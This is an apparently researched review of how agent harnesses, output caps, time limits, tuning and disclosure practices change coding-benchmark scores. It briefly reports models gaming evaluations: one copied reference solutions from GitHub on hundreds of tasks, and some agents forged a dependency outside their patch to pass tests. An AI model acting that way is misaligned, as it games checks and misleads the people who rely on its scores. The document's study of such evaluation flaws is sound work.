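There is little evidence for coding. On its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the leaderboard had 24 models but only 26 pairs of model and harness. Only two models ran in both harnesses, so any estimate of the interaction between model and harness is very uncertain. Estimates from small complete grids are also uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which crossed a few models with four harnesses and four benchmarks, estimated a reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

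If the aim is only to rank configurations on one task, reruns can raise the reliability. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of a single run:

reliability of k runs = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.4, six runs give a reliability of 0.8. The study also warns that a completed run may not be a genuine attempt, for example if the agent used the wrong model. Reliability can then be high just because some configurations consistently fail to try the task.

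### When "no significant difference" means little

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. To show that two configurations perform about equally well, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference that is narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters. In an equivalence test, the evaluator sets a margin, such as 5 points either way, and checks whether the whole 90% interval falls inside it. A 90% interval is usual because it leaves a 5% error rate at each end.

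These invented results assume a 13% flip rate and a 5-point margin.

| Tasks | Measured difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +1 point | −8 to +10 | Could be a large gain or a large loss |
| 445 | +1 point | −2 to +4 | Not significant, and too small to matter |
| 2,000 | +2 points | +1 to +3 | Significant, but too small to matter |

If two configurations are truly equal, about 445 tasks give an 80% chance of showing that their scores are within 5 points of each other. A 3-point margin takes about 1,240 tasks, and a 2-point margin about 2,800.

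The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results and base it on the decision to be made, for example by using the smallest gain that would justify switching models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model. Liu and Han began with a 10-point margin and tightened it to 5 after running their larger task set. Tightening a margin is less worrying than loosening it, since a narrower margin makes equivalence harder to show, but a margin fixed beforehand is more convincing.

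## Testing whether a different harness changes the result

Published estimates of how much changing the harness changes a coding score range from under 2 points to nearly 30. Some of the largest come from leaderboards or single runs, but others persisted when researchers repeated the runs. Several of the smallest are averages over models, in which large effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

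These tests use repair tasks, terminal tasks and similar work, so they don't show how much a harness changes review recall. The effect could well be larger in review, because a review harness may discard findings before anyone sees them, while a repair harness passes on whatever code the agent leaves behind. In one comparison, changing one filter that discards findings roughly doubled the recall of what Kodus's reviewer delivered.

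### Large gaps on leaderboards and benchmarks

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists the same model in many harnesses. Among the entries Gorinova and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6's best and worst scores were almost 22 points apart. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, also finds large gaps between Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries that share a model. These gaps are much larger than the standard errors of most of those entries, so noise is a poor explanation. But submitters choose the harness and its settings, and may work harder on some entries than on others, so the gaps are weak evidence of the harness's own effect.

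Claw-SWE-Bench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, gives every harness the same task message, repository and one-hour limit. According to Liu and Han, the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points in an earlier version. The revised version tests seven harnesses and averages three runs of each configuration. The table shows pass rates for five of the seven.

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
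|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% |

Hermes Agent leads GenericAgent by about 10 points on GLM 5.1 and 24 on Qwen. Much of that gap comes from GenericAgent's low scores, since the other four harnesses in the table are within 4.4 points of each other on GLM 5.1 and 10.3 on Qwen. The gap between the best and worst harness therefore depends heavily on whether a study includes a weak one.

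*When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four harnesses on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with scores averaged over four runs. With MiniMax, OpenCode scored 18.0 points higher than DeepAgents. Pi had the highest average across all four models, 1.3 points above OpenCode. Each harness had the highest score, or tied for it, with a different model.

Changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost to it in three others. The largest loss was 30 points, in Pi.

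### Swapping the harness or just running it again

None of those figures shows how much the results would have changed if the researchers had run the same harness again. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and rerunning every model unchanged in at least one of the three. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four also attempted the remaining tasks, 445 of which could be scored.

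On the hard tasks, rerunning the agent and changing the harness each flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, while changing the model flipped 26%. The agents also edited much the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

A harness that is particularly good at certain tasks should win the same ones again on a rerun. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in each of the two rounds. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These counts are small, but they give no sign that a harness reliably solves its own set of tasks.

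Pass rates can still differ when flip rates are equal, because the flips may mostly favour one harness. The larger task set is more informative about this. The table gives the first harness's pass rate minus the second's, in percentage points, with a 90% interval.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
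| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

Eight of the twelve intervals lie entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model.

The DeepSeek row combines two runs, and the second alone would have been misleading. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second. The 3.4-point difference was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference over both runs was 1.8 points and not significant after correction.

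OpenCode scored worst with Qwen3.8-27B but best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. There it passed 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 percentage points (90% interval 7 to 23). The cause of this lead is unclear, and chance probably inflated it, since it is the largest among 21 such comparisons on the hard tasks. On the larger task set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

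### Responses cut off at the output cap

OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B probably came from a setting that limited each response to 32,000 tokens. The model sometimes reached that limit while still reasoning, and the run ended there because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue after a response is cut off.

OpenCode's cap on response length cut off a response in 34 of its 447 runs on the larger set, and 33 of those runs failed. In 32 of the 34, the agent had not changed any files. Claude Code's cap cut off responses in more runs, 52, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one run failed because of a cutoff. In mini-SWE-agent, the model never wrote a response longer than about 13,000 tokens.

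The 34 truncated runs could explain much of OpenCode's deficit. Its other runs passed about 76% of the time. If the truncated runs had done as well, OpenCode would have passed about 25 more tasks, a gain of 5.6 points. This is probably an overestimate, because a model is likely to produce its longest reasoning on the tasks it is least likely to solve.

Liu and Han tried two fixes. On 73 affected tasks, run twice with each output cap, raising the cap to 131,000 tokens increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146. An improvement this consistent across tasks would arise by chance about 8% of the time. On 41 tasks, adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the average pass rate from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the prompt was needed in just 15% of those new runs, so this test provides little evidence of how well it works. The output cap is the best available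 explanation for the deficit, though neither test proves it. If it is the cause, a developer could recover some of the loss by changing that one setting.

### Work already finished when time ran out

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses with DeepAgents, a harness that works with many vendors' models. Arjmandi ran each configuration twice on 80 tasks, which were private, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

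| Model | Vendor's harness | DeepAgents | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither result shows an advantage, but the intervals leave room for a difference of several points in either direction.

The Opus result depends on how runs that hit the 20-minute limit are scored. DeepAgents was slower and hit the limit in 32 of its 160 Opus runs, compared with one for Anthropic's harness. Arjmandi's software stopped the agent at the limit and graded whatever code it had written, and 11 of those 32 runs passed. Across the whole study, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the limit had a passing patch.

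In design documents filed before the study, Arjmandi planned to count a timeout as a failure. Under that rule, DeepAgents' pass rate with Opus would have been about 43% instead of 50%, and Anthropic's harness would have been nearly 6 points ahead instead of about 1 point behind. Both rules are defensible, because a user who collects the code after 20 minutes gets the fix, but one who waits for the agent to report that it has finished doesn't.

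The rule for scoring runs that hit the time limit can matter even more on an easy benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-swe-agent with a 50-minute limit. The model hit the limit on 78 of 642 tasks, and 65 of those runs passed. Counting those 65 as failures would have lowered its score from 94.9% to about 85%.

More time doesn't always help an agent that times out. In Liu and Han's tests of Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, OpenCode had a shorter time limit than Claude Code, and 12 of its runs timed out. Rerunning OpenCode with the longer limit eliminated the timeouts but only increased the number of passing runs from 31 to 32 out of 89.

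### Small differences with one exception

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models once in each of three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap is 0 to 18 points. A separate table lists one or two fewer solved tasks for four of the six model-harness combinations, which would make the largest gap 10 points. The study is too small to distinguish a moderate harness effect from no effect.

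Dan and colleagues used a much larger set of tasks. They revised SWE-Bench Pro by repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, then ran three models in three harnesses on the remaining 642, scoring one attempt per task. The figures in parentheses are the numbers of tasks solved out of the 51 hardest.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
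| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 barely changed with the harness, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 10.2. The difference in points understates the effect because the scores are close to 100%. Switching from Pi to OpenCode nearly halved Inkling's failures, from about 102 tasks to 54. On the 51 hardest tasks, the gap was almost 22 points.

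The cause of Inkling's trouble with Pi is unknown. The study lost 13 runs because Pi and OpenCode both used a different version of some software than the grader did, but none of those was an Inkling run in Pi.

### Long chains of requests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found some of the largest harness effects in any controlled test. Their benchmark gives an agent a chain of 20 programming requests. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent works on the code it left after the previous request. Nobody tells the agent whether that code was correct. It completes the chain if the final code passes every hidden test.

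The main experiment used mini-swe-agent. Cuadron and Gupta then ran four models in three other harnesses on 58 of the chains, once each. The table shows how many chains each configuration completed. The figures in parentheses include only those in which every request passed its tests at the time and no later request broke those tests.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
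| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 (29) | 31 (27) | 34 (30) | 35 (29) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 (20) | 28 (21) | 32 (21) | 23 (13) |
| Kimi K3 | 30 (19) | 27 (20) | 28 (20) | 22 (16) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 (24) | 15 (11) | 22 (15) | 24 (20) |

Cuadron and Gupta conclude that a different harness doesn't help. That is fair for these three harnesses, since none of them beat mini-swe-agent with any model, but some lowered scores considerably. In five of the twelve comparisons with mini-swe-agent, the whole 95% interval for the difference lies below zero. Chance alone would normally produce at most one such interval. The largest drop was 29.3 points (95% interval 17 to 42), for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex CLI.

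Cuadron and Gupta couldn't enforce the same total limit on tool time in the other three harnesses, and they counted four stalled chains and eight grading errors as failures. At mini-swe-agent's rate, those three harnesses would together have completed 78 more chains than they did, so the twelve chains could explain only a small part of the difference.

The figures in parentheses suggest that harnesses can lower the score in two ways. Opus 5.5 completed about as many chains without a mistake in Codex CLI as in mini-swe-agent (27 against 29), but it recovered from an earlier mistake in only 4 chains, compared with 10. GLM-5.3-Flash mostly made more mistakes in the first place. It broke previously working code far more often in all three alternative harnesses, though Cuadron and Gupta don't identify which harness feature caused this.

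### A vendor's own harness

The evidence doesn't show that each model works best in its developer's harness. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed four fewer chains in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in mini-swe-agent. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led each of the others by about 2 points, but the leads weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the three general harnesses.

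*Finding the Right Fit* reports mixed results too. Claude got its best score with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but did better with OpenHands on the third. GPT did not get its best score with Codex on any of them.

### Why the estimates disagree

Noise in single runs explains disagreements of a few points, but not the largest gaps. With the rerun noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, five identical harnesses run once each on 350 tasks would typically differ by about 4 points from best to worst. For seven identical harnesses averaged over three runs, the gap would be about 3 points. Zheng and colleagues' gaps of 10 and 24 points are far larger, and the 18-point gap in *When Agents Fail* is also an average of repeated runs.

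Unequal adapters can produce a large gap. Zheng and colleagues gained over 50 points by replacing a minimal adapter with a full one. They used full adapters throughout their main comparison, so minimal adapters don't explain the remaining differences, but subtler mismatches might. OpenCode's output cap, for example, was one setting in its connection to the model, and pass rates alone would not reveal it. *When Agents Fail* describes its reversals as differences between whole configurations, including the adapter, tool-call format and runtime settings.

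Tight context windows are another proven cause of score differences between harnesses. Shortening the conversation helped greatly in the smallest window Lewis tested and not at all in the largest. Most current comparisons give agents much more room than that smallest window. With Qwen3.8-27B and a 131,000-token window, mini-SWE-agent exceeded the window on 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks because it never shortens the conversation. The other two harnesses do shorten it, but together they solved only 3 of those 11 tasks.

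It is plausible that submitters' choices inflate leaderboard gaps, but none of these studies reran leaderboard entries under equal conditions to check. Gaps of 18 points or more also appear in tests where one team ran every harness, so large gaps can occur without selective submission.

Weaker models may depend more on the harness, but the evidence is mixed. Scores in the same two harnesses differed by 10 points for GLM 5.1 and by 24 for the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash, and Inkling was the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models. But scores near 100% can make a strong model look less sensitive to the harness than it is. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses under one pass mark (a correlation of −0.73) but not under a stricter one (+0.16). In Cuadron and Gupta's test, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed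 32 chains in mini-swe-agent, so general ability can't explain why GLM-5.3-Flash completed 17 fewer in Codex CLI and GPT-5.6 Sol only 4 fewer.

The type of task probably matters as well. Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in DeepAgents on Arjmandi's 61 repository tasks, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. These differences almost cancel in the overall result. If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this strong would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and 19 problems are very few, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 showed no similar pattern because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet tasks, and its scores in the three harnesses were within 2 points of one another.

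Long chains of requests can turn a small difference on each request into a large one overall. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 24 chains without a mistake in mini-swe-agent and 11 in Codex CLI, a gap of 22 points. If every request is equally likely to go wrong, the error rate per request is 4.3% in mini-swe-agent and 8.0% in Codex CLI. A benchmark of single requests would then show a gap of under 4 points between the two harnesses.

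Some studies report an average effect across models, and others report the largest effect on one model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the separate effects of model and harness on scores from many benchmarks, and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. Its calculation assumes that a harness has the same effect on every model, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another can appear to have no effect. A range also tends to be wider when more models or harnesses are compared, and when the worst one performs especially badly.

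The same caution applies to Dan and colleagues' finding that the harness explains 0.3% of the variation in individual outcomes and the model explains 2.7%. Inkling's 7.5-point drop in Pi contributes to both that 0.3% and a similarly small share explained by the interaction between model and harness. The drop is much more useful than either share to someone who plans to use Inkling.

### Cost

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can differ about threefold in cost per solved task. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan for each task solved in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. On those tasks, 41 of 90 attempts succeeded in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, an attempt in the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than one in the cheapest.

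The number of tokens a harness uses depends on how much text it sends with each call, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many calls the model makes. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions are more than twice as long as OpenCode's and about 20 times as long as mini-SWE-agent's, which take up about 800 tokens. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 calls per task, compared with Claude Code's 104, and used the most tokens of the three.

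The harness's effect also depended on the model in other studies. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. A higher cost doesn't necessarily bring better results. With GLM 5.1 in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, OpenClaw solved more tasks than nanobot and cost less per solved task, $1.36 compared with about $2.18.

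Some published differences in token use between harnesses come partly from how the harnesses count tokens. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is less than mini-SWE-agent's brief instructions alone. An agent normally resends the whole conversation at every turn, so Goose's total probably leaves out most of that repeated text, which OpenCode's total includes. The real ratio is therefore probably much smaller. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible factor but still treat the 40-fold ratio as robust.

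Arjmandi corrected a similar mistake. The first version of the paper reported that DeepAgents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's, but the software had counted cached text twice for DeepAgents. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 against Anthropic's harness and 1.2 against OpenAI's. The Anthropic ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs left no record of their token use. It could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness those runs' costs belong to. Arjmandi compared the recorded total with the vendor's bill, which is a good way to catch such errors.

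A limit on output tokens can turn a difference in token use into a difference in pass rate. In one set of Liu and Han's runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses passed about 83% of the 445 tasks. Liu and Han rescored those runs, counting as failures any that used more than about 7,900 output tokens. Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Liu and Han didn't rerun the agents under that limit, and a harness that warned the model about the limit might do better.

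## Choosing a comparison design and reporting the configuration

The main ways to compare models are to run them all in one common harness, to look for the best configuration for each model, and to test finished products as customers receive them. These designs can produce different winners, as in this invented example.

| | Common harness | Best configuration found | Product as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
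| Model A | 60% | 66% | 61% |
| Model B | 63% | 64% | 67% |

All six scores could be accurate. B does better in the common harness, A does better after both are tuned, and B's product is the better choice for a customer who will use it unchanged.

### One common harness

Running two models in a common harness shows which does better in that harness, because neither has better tools or a longer time limit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, endorse this design for comparing models on long tasks and note that the research group Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for the purpose. Vats and Golev also consider model comparisons valid when the harness is fixed.

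The usual objection to a common harness is that it favours the models that suit it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this, and cite a Terminal-Bench result in which a harness tuned around one model scored lower with another. Even a bare harness favours models that are good at shell commands. Identical settings can also favour one model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues capped output at 4,096 tokens for all three models in their experiment, which may have had this effect.

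They also endorse a crossed design that runs at least two models in each of two harnesses and keeps the tasks, scoring, API settings and stopping rules the same. If one model leads in both harnesses, the objection is much weaker.

Two of the statistics they recommend for this design are easy to misread. One is the number of times a pair of models changes order between two harnesses. Their test of three models in three harnesses found 6 reversals in 9 comparisons. But if the models were equally good, chance alone would produce 4.5 reversals on average, and 6 is the maximum possible with three models and three harnesses. Some of the reversals also depend on leads of half a point on 100 tasks.

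The other statistic, the variation between harnesses divided by the variation between models, was 7.8. The study used models with similar scores and included a deliberately minimal harness, and both choices raise the ratio. The individual differences, reported with intervals, are more useful than either statistic.

### The best configuration found for each model

Tuning each model separately shows how well it can do when set up properly. A model's results with a prompt that works badly for it are poor evidence of what it could do with a better one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do.

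One objection to separate tuning is that it favors the models that are tuned most. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others, so a comparison between the two groups would partly measure METR's effort. The problem is worse on a leaderboard where vendors submit their own entries, because each can tune for its own model as much as it likes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop people from choosing a harness that makes their model look better.

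Equal tuning effort is also hard to define, because equal hours favour the model the engineers already know, while an equal number of attempts favours the model whose good settings are easiest to find.

An evaluator can fix a list of configurations in advance, such as the 12 combinations of three harnesses, two prompts and two effort levels. The evaluator then tries all 12 with every model on a set of tuning tasks and keeps the best one for each model. The choice of list can still favour a model, but less than the choice of a single harness can, because each model needs only one configuration that suits it. Readers can also see exactly how much tuning each model received.

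### Products as shipped

Testing a finished product helps people decide whether to buy it. Vats and Golev argue that the harness and model should be evaluated as a pair, because together they determine what a developer pays, how long the work takes and how much of it needs checking. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl and built their own harness, also argue in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that the model is only one part of what people use.

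Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that this describes deployment correctly. Their objection is to reading the same score as a ranking of models.

A test of products as shipped should leave the default prompt, effort and limits unchanged. Vats and Golev say they tested each harness as a deployable system, but they gave all three largely the same system prompt and a shared set of written procedures. They also capped two harnesses at 40 turns, while the third had no cap. Their study therefore falls between a product test and a controlled comparison of harnesses.

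The main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2 also mix harnesses and effort settings. Dan and colleagues ran most of the Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses, with web tools switched off, and the other models in mini-swe-agent. Opus 5 ran at extra-high effort and Fable 5.1 at high. They call each combination a "system", and the lead of Opus 5 in Claude Code (99.4%) over Kimi K3 in mini-swe-agent (97.5%) should be read as a difference between systems.

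### Mistaking a weak setup for a missing ability

If every model in a comparison is poorly set up, the ranking may still be roughly right. A poor setup is a bigger problem when someone uses the score to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, because that decision depends on the absolute score.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) gives an early example of how large the error can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the paper's simple harness, while the best public harness known to use that model scored 62.2%. The paper treats scores from its simple harness as a conservative "low-elicitation" estimate. Its "high-elicitation" estimate uses the best results on public leaderboards. This estimate is closer to what people could achieve at the time, but almost every data point comes from a different harness.

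Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that passes half the tasks in a test of hacking skill. With a gap of that size, its evaluators could measure 33%, the company could release the model without safeguards, and a user with a better harness could then reach 62%. The opposite error, adding safeguards that the model didn't need, is usually easier to correct.

Only part of the 29-point gap was hidden ability in the model. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best harnesses typically used more computation or gave the model more tools, and they often drew on knowledge of the benchmark, for example by using separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests. Those prompts might not help much with other work. But someone trying to misuse a model can also tailor a harness to the task, so a test for a dangerous ability should allow for some tailoring.

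The gap between harnesses remained in 2026. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite published SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. Starace found that stronger models were not reliably less sensitive to the harness, which is a reason to doubt that the gap will close as models improve.

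A higher score can also come from cheating. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which is more than the gap between the two Opus 4.5 scores. An evaluator should check whether the model looked up solutions before attributing a higher score to better elicitation.

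Refusals can have the opposite effect and hide an ability. NAAIMES advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

### Reporting the best of several configurations

Tuning also introduces its own bias, because the configuration with the highest score probably got there partly by luck. Suppose five configurations are equally good, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. At least one will almost always score above its true level, and the evaluator will pick the highest. On average, that score overstates the true level by about 1.7 points.

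| Equally good configurations tried | Average overstatement by the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |

If one vendor tries 20 configurations and another tries two, the first will appear to lead by about 2 points even when their models are equally good. The bias is smaller if one configuration really is much better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one scores highest.

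The bias is larger with fewer tasks. At the 13% flip rate used earlier, the difference between two configurations on 100 tasks has a standard error of 3.6 points, or about 2.5 points for each configuration. The best of five equally good configurations would then score about 3 points higher than it would on new tasks. Rerunning the winner on the same 100 tasks removes the part of this bias that came from a lucky run, but not the part that came from the configuration happening to suit those tasks.

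Evaluators should choose the configuration on one set of tasks and report its score on another. NAAIMES calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for reading transcripts and trying things out, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score.

Those shares work poorly for comparing similar models on a benchmark of ordinary size. With 500 tasks, they leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, which is enough to detect a difference of about 8 to 10 points four times in five. Tuning on 100 tasks and reporting on 400 would lower the detectable difference to about 5 points. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

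The split should also keep related tasks in the same set. If both sets contain bugs from the same repository, a prompt tuned to that repository will score higher than it would on a new one. And if an evaluator changes the prompt after seeing the final score, the reporting set has become a tuning set, so the next score should come from new tasks.

### What disclosure proposals ask for

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark entry include a "Harness Card" with seven groups of fields:

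- **Execution:** the runtime, network access, and limits on steps and time.
- **Tools:** the list of tools and how they report errors.
- **Context:** how much text the model can see and how the harness shortens it.
- **Scheduling:** the agent loop, retries and the stopping rule.
- **Observability:** the logs that the harness keeps.
- **Verification:** any checks on the output before submission.
- **Governance:** what the agent has permission to do.

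The card covers the harness thoroughly but has no field for reasoning effort or the output cap. A separate table gives the output cap for the paper's own experiment.

Gorinova and colleagues ask for much less: the model, the harness version, the dataset version, and a hash that identifies the software environment. They also want each entry to include at least one test in which something other than the model changes. A leaderboard could enforce these requirements more easily. They describe effort as an under-specified variable that can change results, but they leave it off their list too.

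| Source | Minimum disclosure | Reasoning effort | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Seven groups of harness fields | Not on the card | A common harness, or at least two models in two harnesses |
| Gorinova and colleagues | Model, harness version, environment hash, dataset version | Not on the list | One change other than the model |
| NAAIMES | Model version, provider, code version, prompts, settings and scoring | Required | Depends on the purpose |
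| Dan and colleagues, in practice | Model, harness version, time limit, intervals, some costs, result for each task | Reported for each system | Each model mostly in one harness |

The "locked protocol" that Dan and colleagues use locks network access and grading, which is different from giving agents a common harness. During a run, the agent can reach only the model's own server. Afterwards, the benchmark's software applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and tests it there. This caught agents that had forged a software dependency outside their patch and would have passed if tested in their original environment.

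Their disclosure is among the most complete for a coding benchmark, including exact harness versions and the result for every task. They say they graded the main results in the fresh copy and the harness comparison in the agent's own environment. But the mini-swe-agent scores for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling are identical in both sets of results, so a reader can't tell which grading produced them.

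A complete network block also isn't right for every benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a declared policy instead, because some tasks involve looking things up. Under that policy, an agent on the live web could search, and the benchmark would log what the agent retrieved. According to the paper, scores are also comparable only if the operating system image, application versions and harness packages are pinned and disclosed.

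Official guidance is broader and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims beyond what the benchmark covers.

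NIST's AI 800-2 draft asks evaluators to document their settings and to consider publishing results for each task, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Princeton researchers think the draft is too weak on reruns because it treats the number of attempts per task as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five runs per task in their own work.

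NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft and adds a useful requirement to record every setting tried, including those discarded, so that readers can judge how much selection went into a score. The document formally excludes agent evaluations from its scope because they raise further questions about harness design and reliability, but says many of the same practices apply to them.

### Whether published results comply

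Most published results fall far short of these proposals. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other public sources. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, then checked each for the minimum information needed to repeat the test, such as temperature and the output cap, and 96.5% lacked at least one item. Agent results also needed an evaluation plan and limits, and none had either.

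For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of them.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A setting can appear in a paper's appendix but be missing from the database that Reuel and colleagues searched. A missing temperature also means little for recent Claude models, which don't accept a custom one. The complete absence of plans and limits may partly reflect how leaderboards format their data. Still, a reader who has only the leaderboard lacks the same information.

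Readers can rarely check one report against another. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold isn't adjusted for sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise.

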